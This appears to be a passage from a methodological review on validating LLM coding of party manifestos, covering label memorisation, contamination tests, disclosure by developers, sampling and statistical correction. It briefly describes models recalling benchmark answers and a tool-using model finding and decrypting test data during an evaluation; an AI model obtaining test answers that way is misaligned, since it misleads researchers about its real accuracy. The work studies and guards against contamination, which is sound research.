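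*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems that match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Matching the difficulty addresses the objection that models might score lower on new problems because those problems are harder. Some families of models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference.

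Three newer studies described above have related designs: the 2025 translation study by Kocyigit and colleagues, the 2026 rerun of the V-Dem democracy ratings, and the test of the Manifesto Project's own classifier in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*.

None of these studies compared LLMs on old and new manifesto codes, but the calculation is easy to set up. Suppose a validator draws 1,000 quasi-sentences with old public codes and 1,000 with codes published after the cutoff. An independent human coder, who has seen neither set of official codes, labels the same sentences. The scores are the shares that match the official codes:

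| | Old codes | New codes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Human coder | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

The human coder's result suggests that the new sentences are about 2 points harder. That leaves 7 points of the model's fall to explain.

Some of the 7-point difference could be due to chance. If we treat all four scores as independent, its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.5 to 12.5 points. With only 300 sentences in each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 17, so the true difference could be zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because sentences from the same manifesto tend to resemble each other.

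If recall accounted for all 7 points, the model would have scored 0.73 on the old sentences without it. Assuming that recalled labels are always right, the recalled share m is then

m × (1 − 0.73) = 0.07, so m = 0.26

The model would have to have memorised about a quarter of the old codes. That is far more than the training experiments suggest for a dataset with few copies online, unless the developer fine-tuned the model on it. A validator who gets this result should therefore look carefully at other explanations.

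A model can score lower on new manifestos than on old ones even if it never saw the old manifestos' codes. The new manifestos may mention laws, crises and politicians that are missing from the model's training data but that a human coder knows from the news. The model may also code the old manifestos slightly better because their text was in its training data. The two sets may also differ in ways that affect the model more than a human coder. For example, if more of the new manifestos are in languages with little text online, the model's score will fall but a native speaker's will not.

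The official labels may also have changed, because new coders join the project and its instructions are revised. A model may have learned older coding habits from the project's published examples. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that published labels can follow conventions that nobody could work out from the written rules. A model that has learned such a convention will match more of the old codes without recalling any of them.

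New labels on old texts would rule out several of these explanations. If experts now code some of the older manifestos that have no digital sentence codes, the validator can compare the model's performance on them with its performance on already coded manifestos from the same parties and years. Both sets of texts, and accounts of the events of the period, were equally available as training data, so the model's knowledge of the period should help equally with both. The new coders may still interpret the scheme differently from the old ones, but an independent coder who labels both sets can show how much this affects the comparison.

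A new release of a dataset can include labels that were already public. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* uses 150,000 sentences from a 2025 release, but only 54,159 of them come from manifestos that were not in the 2023 release. The other 64 percent or so had been available for longer. Of those 54,159 sentences, 2,443 repeat a statement from an older manifesto word for word. A validator therefore has to check whether individual sentences, as well as documents, appeared in earlier releases.

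Old labels in the new set make recall harder to detect. Suppose recall adds 7 points to the score on old labels, and 64 percent of the supposedly new items also have old labels. Recall then inflates the score on the new set by about 4.5 points, leaving a difference of only 2.5 points between the sets. The validator might attribute that difference to chance and conclude that the model is uncontaminated.

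A validator also has to check the dates against the particular model. A sentence first released in 2025 is new to a model with a 2024 cutoff, but may be in the training data of one released in late 2026. If a developer's stated cutoff covers only the main stage of training, the fine-tuning data could still include labels published shortly afterwards.

### What each test rules out

The table assumes that the model passes, and that the validator has used enough items to detect a difference that would matter.

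| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral category names | Reliance on familiar names alone | Recall of a code, matched to its new name through the definition |
| Swapped category names | Automatic use of the familiar or stored name | The same kind of recall |
| Exclusion rule or edited sentence | Recall that overrides the text and codebook | Recall where the text is unclear |
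| Vague sentences without context | Frequent use of memory to fill gaps | Recall that only the surrounding text would trigger |
| Masked names | Reliance on the hidden names | Recognition from the wording, and recall of individual sentences |
| Paraphrase | Recall that depends on the exact wording | Recall that survives rewording |
| Old and new labels, with a human coder | Large inflation from old labels, if the new ones really are new and the sets are comparable | Small inflation, or inflation hidden by other differences between the sets |

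## Who has to show that validation data are clean, and how much evidence is enough?

Even a validator who runs every available test cannot completely rule out that the model is recalling the labels. Some doubt therefore remains, and Törnberg writes that "the burden of evidence is on the validator". On this view, a high score on public labels does not establish that a model codes well if nobody knows whether it has memorised them. The validator has to give readers a reason to trust the score, even if nobody has shown contamination.

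### Why the validator has to answer

A researcher who says that validation data are clean and a critic who says that the model has memorised the labels are both making claims, so the usual rule that people must support their claims doesn't by itself settle who has to provide evidence. But the critic only needs to claim that nobody has ruled memorisation out, which is usually true when the labels are public and the model is closed.

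The practical reasons for putting the burden on the validator are stronger. The validator chose the data and can usually pay people to code a few hundred new texts. Readers can't do that for every article, and they may be unable to rerun the model because providers withdraw old versions.

The validator also gains from a high score and has many ways to get one. *Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, tested 18 models with several prompts per task. In 94.4 percent of the comparisons where human labels showed no significant difference between two groups of texts, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70 percent. These are statistical results, not validation scores, but a validator has the same freedom to choose among models and prompts. A validator who tries several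 models on public labels and keeps the top scorer may pick the one that has memorised the most.

New labels can be expensive, however. Törnberg recommends at least 20 to 30 examples of each category, which means at least 1,120 quasi-sentences for the Manifesto Project's 56 categories. A random sample would have to be far larger, because finding 20 examples of a category that covers one sentence in 200 takes about 4,000 sentences. The argument from cost is therefore strong for a study of one or two common categories but much weaker for one that uses the whole scheme.

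### Objections to the rule

The most serious objection is that validators can't meet this burden for a closed model, because only the developer can search the training data for the labels. It does seem unfair to make a political scientist answer for a company's secrecy, but that doesn't make the score more informative. Validators also have options that don't depend on the developer, such as choosing a model with published training data, which Törnberg calls the best practice. Evidence that any recall is too small to change the conclusion should also be enough, even without proof that the labels were absent.

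Another objection is that the risk may be small. It probably is small for the manifesto codes, unless a developer has fine-tuned a model on them. A validator can fairly cite the training experiments as evidence of this.

A strict rule could also throw away useful comparisons. No single team could privately recode anything like ManifestoBench, which covers 32 languages. *Large Language Model Hacking* itself relies on datasets with public labels, but possible recall does little to weaken its main finding, that LLM labels often lead to wrong conclusions, because recall would normally bring the LLM's labels closer to the human ones and so hide errors. Uneven recall is an exception, since a model that had memorised the labels for Labour's manifestos but not the Conservatives' could create a false difference between the parties. Public labels therefore need little further evidence to show that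 a model codes badly, but more to show that it codes well.

Comparisons between prompts are also fairly safe. If one model recalls 30 percent of the labels whichever prompt it gets, a true difference of 10 points between two prompts shrinks to 7, but the better prompt still scores higher. The comparison is unreliable if one prompt triggers more recall, for example by naming the dataset.

### What developers disclose

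Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, would move part of the burden of proof to developers. They argue that a developer who publishes scores on public test sets should also release the training data or report how much of each test set appears in it. They compare this disclosure to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with their estimates.

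They checked the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Nine developers gave enough information. Four released their training data, and five, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1, published an analysis. Anthropic had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google had given too little detail for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Benoit and colleagues used both of these models, along with a third, to place party manifestos.

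A developer's assurance can also be wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI reported excellent results for GPT-4 on Codeforces programming problems and said there was no contamination. In a later outside check, the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Even if the newer problems were harder, that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

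The proposal would be of limited help to political scientists, because developers would report overlap only for the test sets on which they publish scores, and they have little reason to publish scores on manifesto coding. Most developers also measure overlap by searching for matching strings, which misses paraphrases and translations and does not show whether the labels leaked along with the texts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of CivilComments, a dataset drawn from news sites, whose overlap with a training corpus probably comes from news articles. Manifestos would show a similar overlap because parties post them on their websites. A useful overlap figure would have to count the sentences that appear with their codes.

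Developers themselves may not know whether a model was trained on a given dataset. Training has several stages that use different data, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some companies keep poor internal records of them. The same researchers also tried to get developers to use a shared procedure. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the effort stalled because companies had little incentive to join.

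Disclosure seems to have got worse since then. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may be due to new criteria and newly scored companies. But companies disclosed especially little about training data, and their reporting of train-test overlap was also weak. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows OpenAI falling from second to last among the six companies scored in all three years. OpenAI's fall matters for annotation research because over 80 percent of the annotation studies that Baumann and colleagues reviewed had tested GPT models. Meta, whose analysis for Llama 3.1 had met Zhang and colleagues' standard, released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. IBM scored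 95, which shows that commercial developers can disclose much more than most do.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 software problems taken from open-source projects, and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one reason. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its official solution, and 15 turns to try to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, every model reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem description. The other reason was that many of the hardest problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

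The post gives striking examples but no count of the contaminated problems and no estimate of how many points recall added, so it can't be used to correct old scores. Its method is more useful to validators, because it needs only the models' text replies. Labels can also be bad even if no model has memorised them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding much less contamination in it, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit suggested that about 30 percent of the replacement's tasks were broken.

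### How much recall a claim can survive

The amount of evidence a validator needs depends on how far the score lies above the accuracy that the study requires. Let A be the observed score and t the lowest acceptable accuracy. If the model recalls a share m of the labels and is right on a fraction r of those, its accuracy when it codes the rest is

a = (A − m·r) / (1 − m)

This stays above t as long as

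m < (A − t) / (r − t)

In the running example, the score is 0.755. If the study needs 0.70 and recalled labels are always right, the limit is 0.055 / 0.30, or about 18 percent. Setting r to 1 is the cautious choice, because a lower value would allow more recall. The limit shrinks quickly as the required accuracy approaches the score:

| Accuracy the study needs | Tolerable recalled share |
|---|---|
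| 0.60 | 39% |
| 0.65 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 18% |
| 0.74 | 6% |

The validator now has to show that the recalled share is below the limit. Suppose they probe 200 randomly chosen validation items for memorised labels and find none. If probing would detect recall in a share p of all the items, the chance of finding none in 200 is (1 − p)<sup>200</sup>, which is about 5 percent when p is 1.5 percent. The validator can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the detectable share is below about 1.5 percent.

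The probe will miss some recalled labels. If it detects one in five, the limit on the recalled share is 1.5 / 0.2, or 7.5 percent. That is well under 18 percent, and the claim would hold even if the probe detected only one recalled label in twelve. With three hits out of 200 instead of none, the limit would rise from 7.5 to about 19 percent, which is too high to support the claim.

The catch rate is the weakest part of this calculation. A validator can estimate it on the Manifesto Project's worked examples, or on an open model fine-tuned on some of the codes, but the labels in both cases are likely to be easier to detect than a label seen once or twice in training. In one trial described earlier, a completion test caught at most one in 100 items on which the model had just been fine-tuned. At that rate, 200 clean probes would rule out nothing, because the limit would be 150 percent. The validator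 would need about 1,600 clean probes to bring the limit below 18 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the probe is equally likely to catch every recalled label. A model might recall labels only when prompted to code a sentence, in which case no number of clean probes would rule out recall. The sample has to cover many manifestos too, because a model may have memorised only one country's file.

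The 18 percent limit also assumes that the recalled items are as hard as the rest. In the worst case, the model would have got all of them wrong if it had coded them instead of recalling them. Each percentage point of recall would then add a full point to the score, so the tolerable share would be only A − t, or 5.5 percent, and the bound of 7.5 percent would be too high.

Sampling error in the score also matters. With 500 validation items, the 95 percent interval around 0.755 runs from about 0.717 to 0.793. At the lower end, the tolerable share is only 6 percent, even if the recalled items are of average difficulty. With 2,000 items, the lower end is 0.736 and the tolerable share is 12 percent. A validator with a small dataset and a narrow margin may find it easier to code new texts than to argue about contamination.

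### When the labels feed into a result

The required accuracy is hard to choose because, as Ludwig and colleagues point out, even an accurate model can mislead if its errors are related to what the researcher is comparing. Suppose a model codes 1,000 sentences from Labour and 1,000 from the Conservatives, and it wrongly labels 100 of the Labour sentences "welfare" but makes no other mistakes. It is 95 percent accurate, but it overstates Labour's share of welfare sentences by 10 points.

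Baumann and colleagues measured how often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, including several of party manifestos, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels. They counted the LLM-based conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels showed a difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed it in the opposite direction.

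With equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference, the conclusions were wrong in 31 percent of cases for GPT-4o, the best model, and 50 percent for the smallest models. Random labels would have led to wrong conclusions in about 53 percent. GPT-4o found a difference in 26 percent of cases where there was none. Where there was a real difference, it missed it in 32 percent of cases and got its direction wrong in another 4 percent. Detailed coding of manifesto topics was among the riskiest tasks, with error rates above 65 percent for some models.

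Higher accuracy generally reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions in 16 percent of cases. A validator who sets t at 0.70 because it sounds acceptable has therefore not shown that 0.70 is enough for the study.

The models tested are now well behind the best ones, so the 31 percent figure is not an estimate for a current system. The researchers also treated the human labels as correct, and could count a conclusion as wrong because a result moved from just below the usual significance threshold to just above it. Errors were most common near that threshold, but they also occurred far from it.

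The study also gives validators a reason to collect their own labels. Researchers who used 100 human labels and no LLM labels would have found false differences about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 38 percent with uncorrected LLM labels. However, they would have missed more of the real differences because the sample was so small.

Many papers that promote LLM annotation do not ask whether validation data are clean, because they disregard validation itself. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested LLMs as annotators or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended LLMs, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregarded validation. Only four of the 93 mentioned that LLM labels could lead to false statistical conclusions.

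### What journals and guides ask authors to report

Most current guidance makes authors say which model they used and how they checked its output, but not whether the model could have seen the answers:

| Guidance | Model version | Checks by people | Contamination of validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg | Yes | Validation of every task | Avoid public databases; burden on the validator |
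| *Large Language Model Hacking* | Yes, for all models tried | As many expert labels as possible | Not in its list of recommendations |
| GUIDE-LLM checklist | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| *American Journal of Political Science* | When available | Degree of human oversight | No |

The need for validation is well established. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching argued in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) that researchers have to check each new use because LLM performance varies so much between tasks and datasets.

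*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science. A panel of experts voted on each item, with 80 taking part in the final round, and items needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included. The item on human validation passed, but the one on training data leakage did not and is only optional. Some experts may have thought it too narrow, because the checklist also covers studies in which an LLM only chats with participants or helps to write questionnaires. Feuerriegel and colleagues nevertheless warn that earlier exposure to test materials threatens a study's validity and that memorisation tests are often imperfect.

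The item's format is also weak, because the *GUIDE-LLM* template invites authors to describe any steps against leakage but the answer box offers only "Yes", "No" and "N/A". Most nearby items have room for a description. The compulsory item on human validation covers who checked the output, how they chose the cases and how much they agreed, but not whether the human labels were already public.

The *American Journal of Political Science*, which published Benoit and colleagues' study, has focused on disclosure of AI use. Reiter and Berinsky (2025) introduced the journal's first rules in *AJPS AI Policy* and noted that other political science editors also favoured disclosure, partly because no reliable tool could detect AI use. In April 2026, their *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* told authors to give the exact version of each tool and ruled out names such as "ChatGPT". The August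 2026 AJPS policy requires the version only when it is available. It also makes authors responsible for the accuracy and validity of anything AI produces. Törnberg places the burden on authors too, but an author can comply with the AJPS policy without saying where the validation labels came from.

Newer proposals may not fill the gap. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) compares its twelve reporting items with GUIDE-LLM and the checklists of three AI conferences. Its items cover prompts, settings, costs and what happens when a provider retires a model, but none concerns overlap with training data. Osorio's *Introducing TTAMRE* proposes standards for political science that include a heading for annotations, where an item on overlap would fit naturally.

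A reporting item that applies only to some studies might win more support than one that applies to all. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) already has such items, such as those for studies that use fine-tuning. A similar item for studies validated on public labels could require authors to state when and where the labels appeared, the model's training cutoff, the accuracy the study needs, and the number and result of any memorisation probes. Authors could report most of this in a short paragraph.

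Better reporting can cause contamination. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their human and LLM labels along with their code, so that others can check the work. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises holding the labels back until the experiment is over, but this only postpones the problem. Anyone who later uses the published labels to validate a newer model has to show again that the model has not memorised them.

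## What should be used to validate a model instead?

The main alternative to a public dataset is to draw a random sample from the target corpus, have people code it, and compare their labels with the model's. The model cannot have memorised these labels, because they have never been public. Using the target corpus also avoids the risk that a public dataset is easier or harder to code than the researcher's own texts.

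### Coding a random sample

Researchers should use other texts to develop the codebook and the prompt, and finish both before anyone codes the validation sample. Törnberg rules out using validation data to improve the prompt, because a prompt adjusted to particular items will do better on them than on the rest of the corpus. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* adds that researchers should decide in advance how much agreement their study needs, because they may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves.

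The validator then draws items at random from a list of everything in the target corpus. Two trained people code each item separately, without seeing the model's labels, and then settle their disagreements. They should see as much of the surrounding document as the codebook assumes, even if the model is given less, because their labels serve as the correct answers.

The rule about hiding the model's labels is easy to break. The same guide allows a strong LLM to draft the labels for people to check. This saves time, but a coder who sees a plausible label will probably accept it in doubtful cases, where independent judgement matters most. Using a different LLM for the drafts helps only partly, since two models may make the same mistakes.

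Finally, the validator runs the model with the fixed prompt and compares the labels once. If the validator rewrites the prompt because the score is disappointing, the sample becomes development data and the new prompt must be tested on a new sample.

### How many items to code

For a simple random sample of n items and an accuracy of p, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

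With 300 items and 80 percent accuracy, that is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 300) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items:

| Items coded | Margin of error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 600 | ±3.2 points |
| 1,200 | ±2.3 points |

*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers use the verb "consider", rearranges the formula to calculate the sample size needed for a chosen margin of error. For a margin of one percentage point either way and an expected accuracy of 96 percent, the sample needs about 1,475 items from a very large corpus, or 1,286 from a corpus of 10,000. Few studies of manifestos need that much precision.

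Ten sentences from each of 30 manifestos will usually give a less precise estimate than 300 scattered sentences, though coders may prefer to read them. If a model's errors within a manifesto have a correlation of 0.05, the 300 clustered sentences give only as much precision as about 207 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.05)), and the margin of error grows to about 5.5 points.

Validating a model on each category takes far more items than validating its overall score. Törnberg's minimum of 20 to 30 examples per category gives only a rough estimate. If the model finds 16 of 20 welfare sentences, the 95 percent interval for its true success rate runs from about 58 to 92 percent. If it finds 24 of 30, the interval runs from about 63 to 90 percent. A sample this small is enough to detect that a model fails badly on a category, but not to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. For a more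 exact sample size, Törnberg suggests a power analysis, which calculates how many examples are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

A random sample of 300 sentences will contain only one or two from a category that makes up 0.5 percent of the corpus. The validator can get more sentences from that category by stratified sampling, which divides the corpus into groups and samples some more heavily than others. The validator can conveniently use the model's labels to form the groups, as long as the coders get the sentences in mixed order and do not know which group each came from.

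Suppose the model labels 100 of 20,000 sentences "multiculturalism". People code all 100 and agree with 70, so precision is 0.70. They also code 400 of the other 19,900 sentences and find one that the model missed. That corresponds to about 50 missed sentences in the corpus, so estimated sensitivity is 70 / (70 + 50), or 0.58. But one hit in 400 is compatible with anything from 1 to about 276 missed sentences, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 0.20 or as high as 0.98. It would help to code a third group of sentences that contain relevant keywords or that a second model put in the category, because most of the missed sentences are likely to be in that group.

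After stratified sampling, each coded sentence has to be weighted by the number of sentences it represents. *A Methodological Guide* recommends a sample balanced across categories, which is sensible for studying errors, but the unweighted accuracy on a balanced sample is not the model's accuracy on the corpus. Dividing the sample into too many groups also defeats the purpose of stratifying. In the study of "consider", full stratification would have produced 1,441 groups, nearly one for every item in the sample.

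Random samples can also miss errors that come from a model's general knowledge. Wang and Song point out that such samples seldom include uninformative texts about famous people, for which one of their models supplied missing information from memory. Human coders who recognise the person may make the same mistake. For manifestos, the validator could add vague sentences and tell the coders to use only what the text supports.

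### Choosing between models

*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) shows why researchers can't rely on somebody else's validation. It compares six open-weight models on four political science tasks, and a different model came first on each. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six, did best at sorting 4,165 speeches from New Zealand's parliament into eight broad topics based on the Manifesto Project's scheme.

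Common advice about prompts was just as unreliable. Adding coded examples raised DeepSeek R1's F1 score from 0.39 to 0.68 on a task about climate speeches, but it lowered the average scores of the two models that had done best without examples. Telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its score on the climate task from 0.57 to 0.23. Newer models outperform all six, so the rankings are out of date, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to test any model on the task at hand.

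McLaren and colleagues turn these results into what they call a validation-first framework, which takes the decisions in this order:

1. Shortlist two or three model families that fit the available hardware, budget and time.
2. Run them with a plain prompt and no examples on a human-coded sample, usually a few hundred documents spread across the categories.
3. Keep the model that does best on that sample.
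4. Try adding coded examples if the results are not yet good enough.
5. Try other styles of prompt only if the results are still unsatisfactory.

Researchers who revise the prompt or codebook should keep a separate test set and report the score on it. Alternatively, they can give the model the same codebook the human coders used, without revising it.

The separate test set matters even if nobody changes the prompt, because choosing the model with the highest score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose six models each have a true accuracy of 75 percent and each codes 300 items. If their errors were independent, the best of the six would score about 78 percent on average by luck. This inflation is smaller when the models tend to get the same items wrong, but it doesn't disappear.

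The framework protects against tuning a model to the sample, but it protects against recall only if the human labels are new. McLaren and colleagues took the labels for three of their four tasks from earlier researchers' published materials, which is reasonable for a comparison of methods. But if a researcher followed the steps with public labels, a separate test set from the same dataset would be just as exposed to recall.

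### Keeping the new labels private

Keeping the labels private is fairly easy during the study, because the model needs only the texts and the labels can stay on the validator's computer. The exception is a prompt with coded examples, which shows the model some labels, so the validator should take those examples from outside the sample. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) regard such prompts as test data too and advise against posting them online.

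The texts may still end up in a later model's training data. Jacovi and colleagues would therefore refuse to send test data to any closed model whose provider offers no way to exclude the data from training. Sending a sentence without its label does much less harm than sending both, although they note that a developer could label the texts itself. The validator should keep a copy of the provider's terms that applied when the texts were sent.

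Jacovi and colleagues recommend publishing the data in encrypted form after the study, with the key beside it. A password-protected zip file is enough. Anyone who wants the data can open it, but a crawler that collects readable text can't read the contents. The password is needed because some crawling systems automatically unpack ordinary compressed files. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, to stop people reposting the data in plain text, and mention repositories that block crawlers by controlling access.

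These measures assume that developers want to keep test data out of training. They also date from 2023, before models could routinely browse the web and run programs. A current model with those tools could find the file, read the password and open it during a test. *Benchmark Contamination* treats answers found during a run as a separate kind of contamination, which keeping test data out of training cannot prevent. For text coding, the validator can prevent it by switching the tools off.

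The same paper argues that keeping a test set private blocks only one of five ways a model can gain an unfair advantage. Training may still have exposed the model to the documents behind the test, later events that give away the answers, or the usual pattern of the questions. These advantages are less of a problem when the test set is a random sample of the target corpus than when it is an ordinary benchmark, because the model will have the same advantages on the rest of the corpus.

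Coders can contaminate the labels by using an LLM themselves. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers used LLMs for their tasks. That estimate came from writing tasks, and LLMs have become far more common since. Suppose 40 percent of the "human" labels come from the model under test, and the model agrees with the coders' own judgement on 70 percent of the others. Measured agreement will then be 82 percent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), by the same calculation as for recalled labels. A few trained coders working on computers without internet access are safer than an anonymous crowd.

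Keeping labels out of training data can conflict with open science, because readers need the labels to check the validation and other researchers may want to correct or reuse them. Encrypting the labels and publishing the key meets the first need almost completely. A no-derivatives licence, however, would stop other researchers from publishing a corrected or extended version of the dataset.

For a typical validation sample, publishing the encrypted labels is the better choice. A few hundred sentences from one project are of limited use for building other datasets, but readers can't assess the study without them. The choice is harder for a large dataset that many people will want to extend. Its creators could publish most of it openly and encrypt a random part for testing.

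### Correcting later estimates

Researchers can also use the sample to correct later estimates for the model's errors, as Ludwig and colleagues recommend.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced a method called design-based supervised learning. It gives every text in the corpus a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

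Here g is a prediction of the human label from the model's label and anything else the researcher knows about the text. Y is the human label, R is 1 if people coded the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human coding.

Suppose a model labels 300 of 1,000 sentences "welfare". The researcher picks 100 of the 1,000 at random for people to code, so π is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let g be the model's own label, with 1 for welfare and 0 for anything else:

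| Coded by people? | Model's label | Human label | Sentences | Corrected value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | – | 270 | 1 | 270 |
| No | 0 | – | 630 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 | −54 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 | 20 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 260, so the corrected share of welfare sentences is 26 percent instead of 30. Values such as −9 correct the total because each error in the sample stands for about ten in the corpus, though they make no sense as labels for single sentences. The researcher can use the corrected values in place of labels in a regression, for example to compare parties.

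A more obvious approach, which *Large Language Model Hacking* also describes, is to replace the model's labels with human labels wherever human labels exist. In this example, that would fix 8 errors and leave the estimate at 29.6 percent, because the errors in the other 900 sentences would remain.

Egami and colleagues tested their correction method on a range of classification tasks. In one, a model labelled 500 texts for misinformation and was right 78 percent of the time. The share of misinformation estimated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value in fewer than 1 percent of trials. Correcting the estimate with 100 human labels removed almost all of the bias, and the intervals then contained the true value 96 percent of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone. The model's labels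 helped, but most of the information came from the human labels. The gain should be larger with today's more accurate models.

The sample doesn't have to be huge. Ludwig and colleagues got good results with as few as 125 hand-coded bills. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found corrections unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. It compared Egami and colleagues' method with a rival, prediction-powered inference, on four datasets. Both were usually better than the expert labels alone, and Egami and colleagues' method was usually the better of the two. But on one dataset their method did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why.

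As in the earlier comparison of left-wing and right-wing manifestos, the correction is too small if the human labels come from a public database and the model has memorised some of them. If memorisation halved the model's errors on the 100 coded sentences here, the corrected estimate would be 28 percent instead of 26.

Labels from a public database break the method's main assumption, that every text in the corpus had a known, nonzero chance of being chosen for human coding. Sentences without public codes had no chance of being in the database. The method can still work when only some sentences in the target corpus have public codes, provided that people freshly code a random sample of the whole corpus. Memorised and unmemorised sentences will then appear in the sample in about the same proportions as in the corpus.

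Errors by the new coders are a separate problem, because the correction treats their labels as the truth. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to samples in which an expert reviews only some of the coders' work. They first use the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then use the result to correct the model's. When the coders' labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error in their experiments by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert-reviewed items alone. The expert has to review some items on which the coders agreed as well as some on which they differed, because reviewing only the disagreements, as many projects do, leaves shared mistakes in place.

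### Validation without human labels

If validation used no human labels, a model could not have memorised the answers. Hansen proposes such a test for cases where human labels are unreliable or too expensive. Its main idea is that a correct label should help to reconstruct the text.

An LLM labels a passage, for example as negative in sentiment. It then writes many new passages with that label, following a short description of the original's subject, length and style. A second program measures how similar in meaning the new passages are to the original. The label passes if the original is about as similar to the new passages as another passage written by the LLM from the same label would be.

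Two further checks have to succeed first. When the LLM labels the passages it has written, it should nearly always give back the label it started from. Passages written from different labels should also clearly differ.

Hansen tried this with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Simple sentiment labels passed on all five example texts. On a five-point scale, the model recovered its own "mostly negative" label only 5 to 7 percent of the time, a sign that the scale was too fine. Hansen also applied the test to Financial Phrasebank, a public dataset of sentences from financial news. Where the human annotators had agreed closely, 82 percent of the model's labels passed the test and 92 percent matched the human labels. Where they had not, 68 percent passed and 65 percent matched.

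Hansen suggests that in some of the disagreements between the model and the people, the model noticed economic meaning that the people had missed. That may be true, but the test can't establish it, because it shows that a model uses a label consistently, and the researcher needs to know whether the model uses it as the codebook requires. Hansen acknowledges that the test would miss a model that mixed up two labels when both reading and writing, but considers this unlikely.

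With a detailed codebook, a milder version of that error is quite likely. A model might put every sentence in favour of full employment under 701 (labour groups) instead of 408 (economic goals). If asked to write a passage for 701, it would write about jobs and then label the passage 701, so it could pass every check while applying the scheme incorrectly.

The method avoids inflated agreement with public labels, and a researcher can apply it directly to the target corpus. Memorisation can still affect the result, because a model that has memorised a well-known passage could raise the similarity by writing something very close to it. In the Financial Phrasebank test, the prompt also included the original sentence as a guide to topic and style, which makes similarity easier to achieve whatever the label.

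Comparing several LLMs is a cheaper way to validate labels without human coders, but it has a similar weakness. Ludwig and colleagues argue that models trained on overlapping data tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Two models could also agree on a public dataset because both have memorised it. Methods without human labels are therefore best used to find unreliable labels before people start coding. Researchers still need a small human-labelled sample to show that the remaining labels are correct.

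### What public datasets are still good for

Public datasets work well for developing prompts. A researcher can use coded manifestos to find out whether a model returns valid codes, which definitions it misreads and whether it needs the preceding sentence. If memorisation hides some problems at this stage, the new sample can still reveal them. New coders can also practise on the public data and compare their answers with the official codes before coding the new sample.

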